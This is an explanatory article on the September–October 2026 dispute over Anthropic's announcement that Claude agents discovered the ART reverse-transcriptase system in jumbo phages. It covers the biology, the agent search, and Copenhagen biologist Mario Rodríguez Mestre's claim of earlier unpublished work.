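# Who gets credit when an AI reports a scientific discovery: the dispute over Anthropic's ART enzyme system

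## What ART is and how the dispute began

ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, is a set of neighbouring genes and repeated DNA that occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, introduced the name on 23 September 2026, when it announced that Claude had discovered the system. Four days later the New York Times reported a claim by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, that his team had already found the same system but not published it, and had shared unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic denied training the model on its users' conversations. The argument continued through October and soon widened. Some biologists objected to calling an AI model a discoverer, and others doubted that ART, as it stands, is much of a discovery.

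### Phages, reverse transcriptases and repeat arrays

A genome is a long sequence of four chemical letters called nucleotides. A gene is a stretch of that sequence that a cell copies into RNA, a shorter-lived molecule with nearly the same alphabet. For most genes, the cell then uses the RNA to build a protein. Proteins that drive chemical reactions are called enzymes. DNA that doesn't encode a protein is called non-coding, but cells still copy some of it into RNA, which can have its own function.

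A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It is little more than a genome in a protein shell. It gets its DNA into a bacterium, uses the cell's machinery to make new phages and, in many cases, bursts the cell to release them. Most phage genomes run to tens of thousands of letters. A jumbo phage has more than 200,000, which leaves room for many genes whose function is unknown.

Bacteria and phages have long fought each other, and biologists search their DNA partly because the weapons on both sides have proved so useful. Anthropic, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), gives the example of restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Researchers learned to use these enzymes to cut a gene out of one species and paste it into the DNA of another, and the biotechnology industry grew from that work.

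Reverse transcriptases are another family with a similar record. They copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. HIV depends on one to get its genes into the DNA of human cells, and laboratories routinely use them to copy fragile RNA into DNA, which is easier to store and read. Bacteria also have many. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in the technical report on ART, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that in bacteria and similar microbes these enzymes often work with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs encoded at the same place in the genome.

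Some bacterial reverse transcriptases defend against phages, and their chemistry can be unusual. *Defense-associated reverse transcriptases define an emerging class of noncanonical DNA-writing systems* (Tong, 2026) lists enzymes that make random single-stranded DNA, long runs of a single nucleotide, and repetitive DNA templated by a protein instead of RNA. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar reverse transcriptase with unfamiliar neighbouring genes therefore has some reason to examine it more closely.

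A repeat array is a stretch of DNA in which similar units recur at regular intervals. The best-known example is the array in CRISPR, an immune system that many bacteria carry. In a CRISPR array, short identical repeats alternate with equally short stretches that mostly come from viruses the bacterium's ancestors survived. The cell copies the whole array into RNA and cuts the RNA into pieces, each matching one past invader. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains that when the invader returns, a CRISPR RNA identifies the foreign genetic code and triggers a "cas" enzyme, which often cuts up the invader.

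CRISPR became a gene-editing tool because an RNA guides its enzyme to the place it cuts, so scientists can change the target by supplying a different RNA. Biologists call such a system programmable, a rare and valuable property. ART has a new enzyme beside a new array, which suggests that the array might guide the enzyme. This possibility is why the comparison with CRISPR drew so much attention to ART.

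### The three parts of ART

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had already identified the reverse transcriptase at the centre of ART. The enzyme's gene is next to a second gene, called the partner gene, which encodes a protein of unknown function.

The array sits next to both genes and consists of evenly spaced, non-coding units of about 200 nucleotides each. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat per array. These figures are consistent if each unit contains the shared repeat plus a longer stretch that varies, in which case a whole array is about 600 to just over 4,000 nucleotides long. A unit in a typical CRISPR array is about a third as long. ART resembles CRISPR in its layout,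 but it has none of the cas genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

Anthropic's claim to novelty is that Claude appeared to be the first to notice that the array and the partner gene belong with the enzyme. Mestre says his team already had this combination.

There is decent evidence that the array has a function. Anthropic's scientists found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin cites older published measurements from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, in which the array accounted for up to 8% of all phage RNA a quarter of an hour into the infection. A phage that makes so much RNA from one stretch of non-coding DNA probably benefits from it. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the reverse transcriptase, much as CRISPR's RNAs direct a Cas enzyme.

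That last step is a hypothesis. The preprint does not show that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on the RNAs from the array. No one knows what the system does for the phage. The anti-phage enzymes that Tong describes may be a poor guide to its function, because ART is found mostly in phages themselves.

No one has shown that ART can edit a gene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that its "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which takes the quotation from the Indian news site ThePrint. For now ART is a candidate system, a group of genes and DNA features that looks like a working unit but whose function no one has demonstrated.

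### The events of September and October 2026

The main dates are these:

- Spring 2026: Anthropic formed a research group to find out whether general AI models could speed up discoveries in biology, and built a laboratory for it.

- 18 September: TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had confirmed running a "wet" lab, one that handles real biological material, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Until that week the public had not known of it. Reuters, in *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), mentions having reported the lab's existence in the same period.

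- 23 September: Anthropic announced ART and released a preprint on its own website. Some 950 agents, copies of Claude that each had a task and tools to carry it out, had searched a DNA database for about 21 hours. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

- 27 September: The New York Times published Carl Zimmer's report of Mestre's account, which reappeared the next day as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system and had not trained Claude on user chats.

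- 28 September: A summary of an MIT Technology Review article appeared as *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). The magazine had described biologists' anger at the word "discovery", and it added that Mestre was giving up Claude altogether.

- By 3 October: ThePrint, in the article that Bot Mutiny cited on that date, had put the matter as a choice between a discovery by Claude and the theft of a biologist's work.

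- 8 October: CNN published its own report, Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why*. Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work.

- 11 October: A preprint on ART appeared on bioRxiv, the main public server for unreviewed papers in biology.

The bioRxiv paper is almost certainly Anthropic's, though readers who have followed the dispute could mistake it for the Copenhagen team's reply. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), an article of 16 October, cites it for a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins), and Yoon and colleagues give the same figure for their own search. If the paper is Anthropic's, the posting moved it from the company's website, where it had been public since 23 September, to an independent server.

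The Copenhagen side had still made nothing comparable public. Mestre's evidence consisted of dissertation drafts and analyses that he had kept private, and Recul pointed out that outsiders could not yet compare the two bodies of work. Much of the October argument was therefore between people who had seen only half of the material.

### Preprints, prior work and priority

Three terms recur throughout the dispute, and people on both sides sometimes blur them.

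A preprint is a paper made public before peer review, in which independent experts check the work for a journal and often demand changes. Preprints let scientists share results months earlier than journals would, and biologists now cite them routinely. Anthropic's announcement quoted Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, who had read the ART preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing"; his favourable reading lends the work some support but doesn't replace peer review.

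Prior work is any earlier work on the same subject, published or not. For ART, it includes the published studies that first identified the reverse transcriptase, which Anthropic acknowledged from the start. It also includes the unpublished work that Mestre describes, which a literature search could not have found.

Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Other scientists grant it through citations, prizes and the names they adopt, usually based on when a finding became public. A team can therefore do the work years before anyone else and still not get priority.

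The parties disagree on four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, even if Anthropic could prove that nothing Mestre typed ever affected the model, he might still have seen the system first.

1. Did anything that Mestre's team shared with Claude reach the model that later ran the search?

2. Does priority belong to the people who first saw the system or to those who first made it public?

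3. How should scientists divide the credit between the model, the people at Anthropic who set it to work and tested its find, and the researchers who had studied these enzymes before?

4. How hard must a company look for earlier work, including work that nobody has published, before it announces a discovery?

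## Anthropic's case: Claude found a system that nobody had published

Anthropic makes two claims about ART, and one could be right even if the other is wrong. The biological claim is that a known enzyme has a repeat array and a partner gene beside it, and that nobody had published the combination. The second claim is about method. Yoon and colleagues, all six of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that language models can notice anomalies in DNA on their own and start biological discoveries from them.

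Mestre's account is a more direct challenge to the biological claim. If his team saw ART first and none of its data reached the model, then Claude independently found, in less than a day, something that specialists had also found. That would be decent evidence for the method, even if Anthropic could no longer claim to have been first.

### Why Anthropic let agents do the looking

Much of the DNA in today's databases comes from metagenomics, in which biologists sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents without growing the organisms one by one. Yoon and colleagues estimate that these databases, which already hold billions of protein sequences, double in size every four years.

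No one can read that much, so biologists write pipelines, which are chains of programs. A typical pipeline starts from a known system, retrieves relatives of its parts and sorts them by features the researchers chose in advance. This works well for finding more of what they already know, but if an enzyme has a strange neighbour that nobody thought to list, the pipeline misses it.

Human experts do catch such oddities, so even large systematic surveys usually end with specialists reviewing the results by hand. This step is the bottleneck because databases grow much faster than the number of specialists. Anthropic bet that a language model could run the programs and also do some of the reviewing.

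The test case was reverse transcriptases, which suit the purpose because the interesting part of a bacterial system is often next to the enzyme.

### From 1.9 billion protein clusters to 19 reports

The agents ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Constantin reports that the team gave Claude only one instruction, to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for unknown reverse transcriptase systems. No human intervened for the next 21.5 hours. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second agent reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

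The agents first collected the reverse transcriptases, which came to about 200,000 clusters, and then examined the neighbouring genes. Bacteria and phages tend to keep genes that work together near each other, so a protein family that turns up beside reverse transcriptases in many different genomes probably works with them. The agents scored 3,564 families as possible partners. They wrote up the cases that looked most promising and passed these reports to human scientists.

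| Stage | Number | Ratio to the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Protein clusters in the database | 1.9 billion | |
| Reverse transcriptase clusters | about 200,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 9,500 |
| Candidate partner families scored | 3,564 | 1.8%, or 1 in 56 |
| Written reports for human review | 19 | 0.5%, or 1 in 188 |

From top to bottom, that is one report for every 100 million protein clusters.

The unit behind these ratios changes between stages. A partner family is a group of other proteins found near reverse transcriptases, and one family can sit beside many different enzymes. The 1.8% is therefore not the share of reverse transcriptases that passed a test. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a simpler account for the public in China's Science and Technology Daily, obscures this by describing agents screening nearly 200,000 enzymes down to about 3,500 candidate systems and then concentrating on 20.

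Most of the public figures are rounded from those in the preprint. An exception is the number 20, which Anadolu Agency also gave, because the preprint counts 19 reports. One report may have covered two candidates, or someone may have rounded up. Using 20 out of 3,500 would make the share kept at the last step 0.57% instead of 0.53%, which doesn't affect the dispute.

The whole campaign used 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The average session used about 227,000 tokens, as much text as a long novel. Each of the 19 reports took an average of about 50 sessions and 11 million tokens.

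That comes to about one token for every nine protein clusters in the database, so the agents can't have read through the clusters themselves. They must have used conventional software for nearly all of the sifting and read only a small remainder. Claude took over the job of the person who runs that software pipeline and inspects its output.

If agents kept opening new tasks, many of the 949 sessions must have started late. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 949 agents worked side by side for the whole period, though some news accounts imply it does.

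Anthropic hopes that searches like this could compress weeks or months of expert analysis into hours, according to 张. That seems plausible for the computer work. But one campaign with one celebrated result can't show how often such a search succeeds. Judging the method requires knowing how many of the other reports also lead to discoveries.

### How one agent noticed the array

ART came from what Constantin calls a side path, not from the scoring of partner families. An agent pulled up the raw DNA beside an unusual phage enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye".

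The agent read the sequence as text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and remarked on the repetition. A person scrolling through the same text could easily miss the repeat in an ART array, since the next copy comes about 200 letters later and may be several lines further down.

Repeats like these are very unlikely to arise from random letters. If the repeated string were only 12 letters long, a random stretch of DNA would match it with a probability of 1 in 4¹², or about 1 in 17 million, because each place has four possible letters. The smallest ART arrays have three copies, so two more stretches would have to match, each at the right distance, and the odds of that are about 1 in 280 trillion.

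This rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show that the array is important. Cells and viruses sometimes make mistakes when they copy DNA and duplicate the same stretch several times in a row, and many of the resulting repeats do nothing that anyone knows of. So the agent's next steps mattered as much as the first glance. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Only then did it file a report proposing ART as a new system. (How good that literature search was has since become part of the dispute.)

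One likely reason biologists who knew the enzyme missed the array is that it encodes no protein. It therefore doesn't appear in a database of protein clusters, and a researcher could study the enzyme's protein sequence for years without looking at the neighboring DNA. Software that searches for CRISPR arrays might also miss it, because such programs generally expect short repeats with short gaps, and ART's units are about three times as long as CRISPR's.

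The best argument for Anthropic's method is that an agent found the array by going beyond the agents' scoring system and looking at the sequence. The scoring system ranked partner proteins, so it too would have missed a stretch of non-coding DNA.

The argument has a limit, because seeing the pattern took no rare skill once somebody was looking in the right place. General-purpose programs for finding repeats have existed for decades, and one of them would probably have flagged the array at once if run there. So it is quite plausible that a specialist who examined the surroundings of these enzymes had already seen it.

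### The signals inside Mythos 5

Anthropic's evidence that the agent noticed the repeats by reading comes partly from session transcripts, which record what each agent read, wrote and ran. But a model's written account of its reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced its output. An agent could write "by eye" when an earlier program had already pointed to the array.

Yoon and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. Researchers study these numbers by looking for patterns that reliably accompany a certain kind of input. One pattern might grow strong when the text is in French, for example, and another when computer code contains a bug. The team reports that specific internal signals in Mythos 5 respond to repeated DNA, and it describes the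 agent's recognition of the array as "attributable" to them.

"Attributable" is a strong word because it implies causal evidence. Researchers could fairly easily show that a signal rises whenever the model reads repeated DNA, including ART's. To show that the signal *causes* the model to notice repeats, they have to interfere with it. They can suppress it and see whether the model stops remarking on repeats while otherwise behaving normally, or strengthen it and see whether the model reports repeats that aren't there.

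The finding is not very surprising. Language models learn by predicting text, and a passage is much easier to predict the second time it appears, so they become good at tracking repetition in writing. It would be more surprising if a model trained on biology could not do the same with DNA.

Still, the result supports Anthropic's account by making it less likely that the "by eye" remark was a lucky guess or an invention. It explains much less about why the agent judged these particular repeats worth reporting. That judgment required some knowledge of CRISPR and reverse transcriptases, and a signal that responds to repetition can't show where the knowledge came from. The signal would presumably behave the same way whether or not the model had been exposed to earlier work on ART. On that question, Anthropic relies on its denial that it trained Claude on user chats.

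### What the laboratory work added

Anthropic's scientists found short RNAs coming from the array, which mattered because a pattern in DNA may be a leftover that the cell ignores. Yoon and colleagues report that this RNA appears "as discrete units" when a phage infects *Staphylococcus*.

The 8% figure for the RNA's abundance is based on older published data. Reusing old data is normal in this field, and an advantage here is that the measurements do not depend on Anthropic's new laboratory.

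It matters that the RNA comes in separate pieces, because a single long RNA might mean only that the cell copies the array by accident along with the genes beside it. Separate pieces suggest that either something cuts the long RNA at regular points or copying starts afresh at each unit. Because the stretches between the repeats vary, each piece has its own sequence, as in CRISPR.

It is reasonable to guess that these RNAs direct the enzyme, but they could instead be the material it copies, since reverse transcriptases copy RNA. Bacterial systems called retrons work in roughly this way. Their enzyme copies part of a non-coding RNA, made from the DNA beside the enzyme's own gene, into DNA. If ART resembles a retron, its RNAs are templates rather than guides, and it shares little with CRISPR beyond the layout. The RNAs might also act without the enzyme.

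The team can't yet distinguish between these possibilities because its experiments so far have not shown any enzyme activity. The obvious next test is to make the enzyme, give it RNA from the array and check for DNA. According to 张, Anthropic itself says that ART's future as a tool depends on experiments to find out what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the system is regulated.

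Before the laboratory work, ART was only a curious stretch of sequence. The work showed that an infected cell copies it heavily into RNA, which justified further study but did not establish what kind of system ART is.

### What Anthropic claims as new, and what it concedes

Much of the later argument is about a few words in Anthropic's September announcement. Manney (2026) reproduces the passage in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*. Anthropic concedes that the enzyme was already known, then writes that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features", meaning the array and the partner protein.

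This claim is narrower than the headline, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, might suggest. It covers only the observation that three things belong together. Anthropic also had to hedge with "appears", since no one can search everyone else's unpublished work.

Still, "notice" was a risky verb. A literature search can support the claim that nobody had published the array, but not that nobody had noticed it, and Mestre says his team had. After he came forward, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, which is the claim it can defend. If the announcement had said "first to report", Mestre's account would not have contradicted it, though he might have been just as unhappy.

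The announcement is a clearer guide than the technical report to what Anthropic believes is new. In the report's abstract, Yoon and colleagues call ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" (reverse transcriptases) coupled with an array and a partner gene. Someone who read only that sentence could easily conclude that the enzymes themselves were unknown. But biologists also use "family" for a newly recognised group with some members already in the literature, and in that sense the phrase is compatible with the concession in the announcement.

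Anthropic also argues that the find is unusual. It writes that ART's characteristics have occurred together in only "a handful of other systems", all of them programmable and able to perform operations such as cutting, copying and pasting DNA. The implication is that ART has a good chance of being programmable too.

This deserves some weight, though probably less than it seems to, because the handful of well-understood systems is a small and biased sample. Biologists put most effort into systems that look useful, so there may be other enzymes with arrays beside them that do something dull and that nobody has characterised. ART's layout is a good reason to run the experiments, but we can't reliably predict the results from it.

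The finding had outside support from Feng Zhang, the CRISPR pioneer, who read the material before the announcement. 张 reports that Zhang called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery and thought that RNA repeat arrays linked to reverse transcriptases deserved closer study. Zhang knows this field extremely well and would have had a fair chance of recognising a system that was already in print. His endorsement can't rule out earlier unpublished work, which he may not have seen. His praise, at least as reported in Chinese, is also milder than Anthropic's own language, because contributing to a discovery is less than making one "autonomously".

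The announcement says that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The search supports this, since it ran for 21.5 hours without human input, but people chose the enzyme family, reviewed the reports and did the experiments.

### What changed after September

By late October, Anthropic had been hearing complaints for a month about the word "discovery" and about who had found ART first. It edited the web page in that time, but the visible changes at the top are mostly cosmetic.

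The version of 7 October has a new video and a corrected spelling of "hot spring". Anthropic also replaced the page's short description, a generic line about the company, with one saying that Claude agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". The new description is more cautious than the headline, and people scanning search results may now see the main gap in the evidence. There is no sign that Anthropic wrote it in response to critics.

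By 28 October Anthropic had moved the announcement from the news section of its website to the research section and divided it into three chapters, on the laboratory, its way of working and ART. It kept the publication date of 23 September. It also kept the claim that had annoyed biologists most. The headline still uses the verb "discovers", and the opening paragraph still credits Claude with finding a "novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction.

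It is unclear whether Anthropic changed its claim of novelty or added citations in the bioRxiv version of 11 October, or whether it revised the "first to notice" sentence further down its own page. Citing earlier work on the enzyme would concede nothing new, since Anthropic has acknowledged that work from the beginning, but changing "notice" to "report" would limit the claim to what a literature search can establish.

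## Mestre's case: the same finding, made earlier and not published

Mestre says that his team in Copenhagen had been studying the enzymes in ART for four years when Anthropic announced its find. The team nicknamed them "jumbotrons", presumably after the jumbo phages that carry them. When Anthropic credited Claude with a discovery, Mestre wondered how much of that discovery had started in his own unpublished work.

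Mestre makes five claims, and the public evidence for them ranges from very good to weak. He says that his team knew about the enzymes, that it knew about the repeats beside them, and that its finding is essentially the same as Anthropic's. He suspects that Anthropic may have trained Claude on work he shared with it. He also argues that the search relied on more human knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests.

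### Four years with the "jumbotrons"

Mestre describes himself on the social network Bluesky as a doctoral student at Copenhagen and lists CRISPR, defence systems and reverse transcriptases among his subjects. A phage reverse transcriptase with a CRISPR-like array beside it closely matches those subjects.

Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, according to the New York Times interview that Bot Mutiny summarises. He also told the newspaper that "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", which dates the observation to September 2025 or earlier. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026, so if Mestre's date is right, his team had seen the array roughly six months before then, and perhaps much earlier.

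The team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, since about 2023, to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish report on the same interview. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's report on his later interview with CNN.

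In an interview with the Turkish agency, reported in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that extensions gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held the team's projects. Claude may therefore have opened files he never pasted into a chat, and he may not know which ones.

Mestre's suspicion was reasonable from his position. He works on an obscure group of enzymes, and for three years he had used Anthropic's model in that work and shown it unpublished results. Anthropic then announced that its model had discovered a system built around the same enzymes.

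### From "this possibility" to "essentially the same finding"

Mestre was careful from the start not to present his concern as fact. He told the New York Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", and Anadolu Ajansı quotes him as saying that he thought it important to raise the possibility. He said then that the important question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his work.

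Three days later, the Spanish news site elDiario.es published a stronger version of Mestre's account. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, Martínez Ron (2026) writes that Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. In the New York Times version, 2022 is only the year he first encountered the enzymes.

The difference matters because Anthropic claims novelty for the array and the partner gene, not the enzyme. "Described" also suggests a written account, and biologists often use the word for a published one. elDiario may well have shortened a longer answer. Unless a document from 2022 turns up, it is safer to credit the team with knowing about the repeats by September 2025 and to treat the earlier date as unconfirmed.

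In an interview CNN published on 8 October, Mestre was firmer than before about the overlap but more cautious about its cause. He called it "essentially the same finding", not a case of two groups studying similar proteins. He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He now found it more plausible that the search had drawn on considerably more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Recul reports that Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

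This was partly a retreat, since the explanation he now preferred no longer needed his own data. But in the interview that Sabah printed on 16 October, he still said that his team's work might have steered Claude to its result, and he repeated that he couldn't be sure. That is compatible with what he told CNN, because a company could in principle train a model on a customer's files without anyone in its biology group knowing and without anyone deliberately taking anything.

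Within days of the announcement, Mestre decided to stop using Claude for anything, despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. Martínez Ron quotes him recommending that others look for alternatives too.

The decision makes sense as a precaution, but it isn't evidence that his data reached the model. A doctoral student with an unpublished dissertation could lose much more from a leak than from changing software. Switching to another company's model would help only if that company handled his files differently. Mestre told the Turkish agency that he would want AI companies in general to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on vague default settings, clearly separate the data a model handles in use from its training data, and provide a way to check which connected services an agent can open.

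### Did his team see ART first?

The team almost certainly knew the enzymes. Anthropic itself says that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and a specialist in this family is unlikely to have missed it. But because the enzyme was already known, the team's knowledge of it does little for Mestre's case, since they could have known the enzyme without knowing ART.

The team probably knew about the repeats too, although the public evidence is Mestre's word. His claim is specific and his colleagues could contradict it, so a false one would be a serious risk for someone about to defend a dissertation. The array is also easy to spot for anyone who looks beside these genes, and the team had several years to look.

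But being "aware" of the repeats could mean having noticed them in one phage, or having worked out that they occur beside the same two genes in phage after phage and probably belong with them. Anthropic's claim is about that association, so noticing the repeats in one phage would not be the same finding. The dissertation drafts should show how far the team had got.

Mestre described the overlap between the two findings most precisely to the Turkish agency, saying that it involves the same genes in the same viruses, not only similar protein families. Taken literally, this covers the enzyme and perhaps the partner gene. It doesn't cover the array, which is not a gene, but his remark about the repeats does.

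The nickname "jumbotrons" may be a further clue. Bot Mutiny's summary uses it for the enzymes, but in the interview Sabah printed, it refers to a genetic system found in giant viruses. If the team had a name for the whole system, it had presumably recognised that the parts go together. It would help to know when the name took on this wider meaning, because after 23 September anyone could have read Anthropic's description of the system.

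Even if the two teams found the same system, they may not have known the same things about it. Mestre's statements are about genes and repeats. Anthropic's scientists also found that the array produces short RNAs during an infection, and that result is a separate contribution unless the Copenhagen team had it too.

The best outside support comes from Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco. Bot Mutiny reports that Shipman told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." The phrase "these systems" is ambiguous. If Shipman meant only the reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages, the remark adds nothing to what Anthropic concedes. If Shipman meant the enzyme, partner gene and array together, specialists had been discussing ART informally for some time, and Anthropic was wrong to say that Claude appeared to be the first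 to notice it, whatever is in Mestre's files.

If ART was already widely known, it would be easier to believe that Mestre's team had seen the repeats. But it would also be easier to believe that Claude had found them without his help, as other people evidently had, and the Copenhagen team would be one of several that found them early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar" to Claude's, according to Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch. When several groups are doing such similar work, an overlap between any two of them is weak evidence that one learned from the other.

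Shipman spoke about the field and Amodei about Stanford. Neither spoke about the work of Mestre's Copenhagen team, so outsiders still have no independent account of what the team knew or when.

### His data, and the word "autonomous"

The evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on Mestre's work is weak. Claude handled his unpublished material, and Anthropic's result is similar to his, but it is unknown whether the first led to the second. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre has said he can't show otherwise.

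The more conspicuous ART is, the less the similarity between Claude's finding and Mestre's should count, because two independent searches for strange things will often find the same one. The agents gathered roughly 200,000 reverse transcriptases and wrote up only about 20 cases, which were presumably among the oddest they could find. Specialists look for oddities too, so the coincidence is less surprising than it must have seemed in Copenhagen. If the databases held thousands of equally strange arrangements around these enzymes, the match would be remarkable.

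Mestre's complaint about the word "autonomous" has much better support, most of it from Anthropic. He told the Turkish agency that Claude had received a narrow biological problem about reverse transcriptases and a dataset that experts had already computed, so it was working within an area that people had defined for it. He said he would call this AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached its result without any contact with his work.

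Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". But the technical report, as Bot Mutiny points out, divides the project into two phases. In the first, agents ran the search and delivered written reports without human intervention. After that, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Directing an analysis is neither prompting nor lab work, so the announcement understates what people did. Amodei was closer to the report when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

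Human expertise may also have shaped the model before the search began. Anthropic describes building a single team for "everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". If some of that training came before the search, the company's biologists could have influenced what the model treated as interesting, apart from what they wrote in the prompt. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted in CNN's report that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

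However, Mestre's point about the dataset is weaker for the array than for the rest of the search. The prepared material was a database of proteins, so it could not have led the agent to a stretch of non-coding DNA, and the agent noticed the repeats during the phase when no human intervened. This disputed observation seems to have been the most autonomous step in the project, provided that nothing from Copenhagen had reached the model.

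### What the Copenhagen team has yet to show

The team had still not made its findings public when Sabah printed the interview on 16 October. The four-year delay isn't suspicious in itself. Biologists who find an odd set of genes have good reason to wait until they know what it does, because a paper that explains a function is worth far more to them than one that reports a pattern. Anthropic, which doesn't know the function either, went from forming a research group to announcing a result in about six months.

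A dissertation or preprint from Copenhagen would let other biologists quickly check whether the two teams made the same finding. They could compare its viruses, gene sequences and repeats with those in Anthropic's preprint. If these largely matched, nobody could reasonably argue that the teams had merely worked on similar proteins.

A document released now would be less useful for showing when the team knew, since they could have revised it after reading Anthropic's announcement. Mestre needs dated records, and he probably has them. Google Drive can keep earlier versions of a file and Slack records the time of every message, so the services he connected to Claude may also hold his best evidence. A draft from before the spring of 2026 that shows the array, the enzyme and the partner gene as one system would establish that his team saw ART before Anthropic's group began work. It would not show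 how Claude came to find the same thing.

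## The objection that a DNA pattern is not yet a discovery

Dated files from Copenhagen could settle who noticed ART first, but several biologists think the order matters less than either side assumes, because noticing an odd pattern in DNA is only the beginning of a discovery. If they are right, neither Anthropic nor Mestre's team can claim much credit until someone shows what ART does.

The critics are right that nobody yet has grounds to call ART important. Their objection to the word "discovery" is weaker, since biologists have long used it for finds that were no further along.

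### Harrington's argument and its supporters

Lucas Harrington, a biologist who co-founded the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences, was among the first to object. Recul reports that Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" on X on 23 September. Harrington posted his criticism there about three hours later, judging by the posts' ID numbers, which encode the time. Mestre had not yet given a public account, so Harrington's complaint was not about who came first.

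Harrington argued that strange clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find, and that the real discoveries come from working out what they do, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), an English summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the dispute. He has experience with both. As a doctoral student, he led a study of Cas14, a family of very small CRISPR enzymes found in DNA databases. The study attracted attention because it showed that Cas14 cuts single-stranded DNA when an RNA guides it.

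The Japanese version of James O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, divides the usual course of such research into three steps. A researcher might find a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme, then work out what the enzyme does, and eventually learn to make it do something useful. Claude's find belongs to the first step, and other people had already found the enzyme.

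Dave Ricks, chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, endorsed Harrington's post. He made a similar point in November about Amodei's prediction that cancer and several other major diseases could be gone in under ten years. IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026) reports that Ricks found this appealing but unlikely, because much of biology is still unknown and randomised trials in people limit the pace. Drug companies see many promising leads fail, so his view of where the difficulty lies is worth considering. But he is not a specialist in phage enzymes, and his endorsement adds no evidence about ART.

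The outside scientists Recul quotes, mostly from CNN's report, are closer to the subject. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and said that they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". The missing mechanism is a more serious gap than the lack of gene editing, which Anthropic never claimed to have shown, though it invited the comparison with CRISPR by naming it in its headline.

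Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more favourable to Claude. He said there had been a real shift, because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He also said that most of the work lies between spotting an interesting pattern and having useful knowledge, which is close to Harrington's view of the biology.

Harrington's argument also applies to Mestre. Unless the dissertation drafts contain evidence of what the system does, the Copenhagen team reached the same early stage sooner but got no further.

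### What it takes to show what a system does

Defence-associated reverse transcriptases, or DRTs, are a good test of Harrington's claim because they are bacterial relatives of the enzyme in ART. Biologists identified several types in 2020 and showed that they protect bacteria from phages, but did not know how making DNA could stop a virus. GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, describes that question as still largely unanswered when Sam Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University took it up. Sternberg's team found that one DRT builds a new gene during an infection, and that the gene's protein stops the infected cell from growing.

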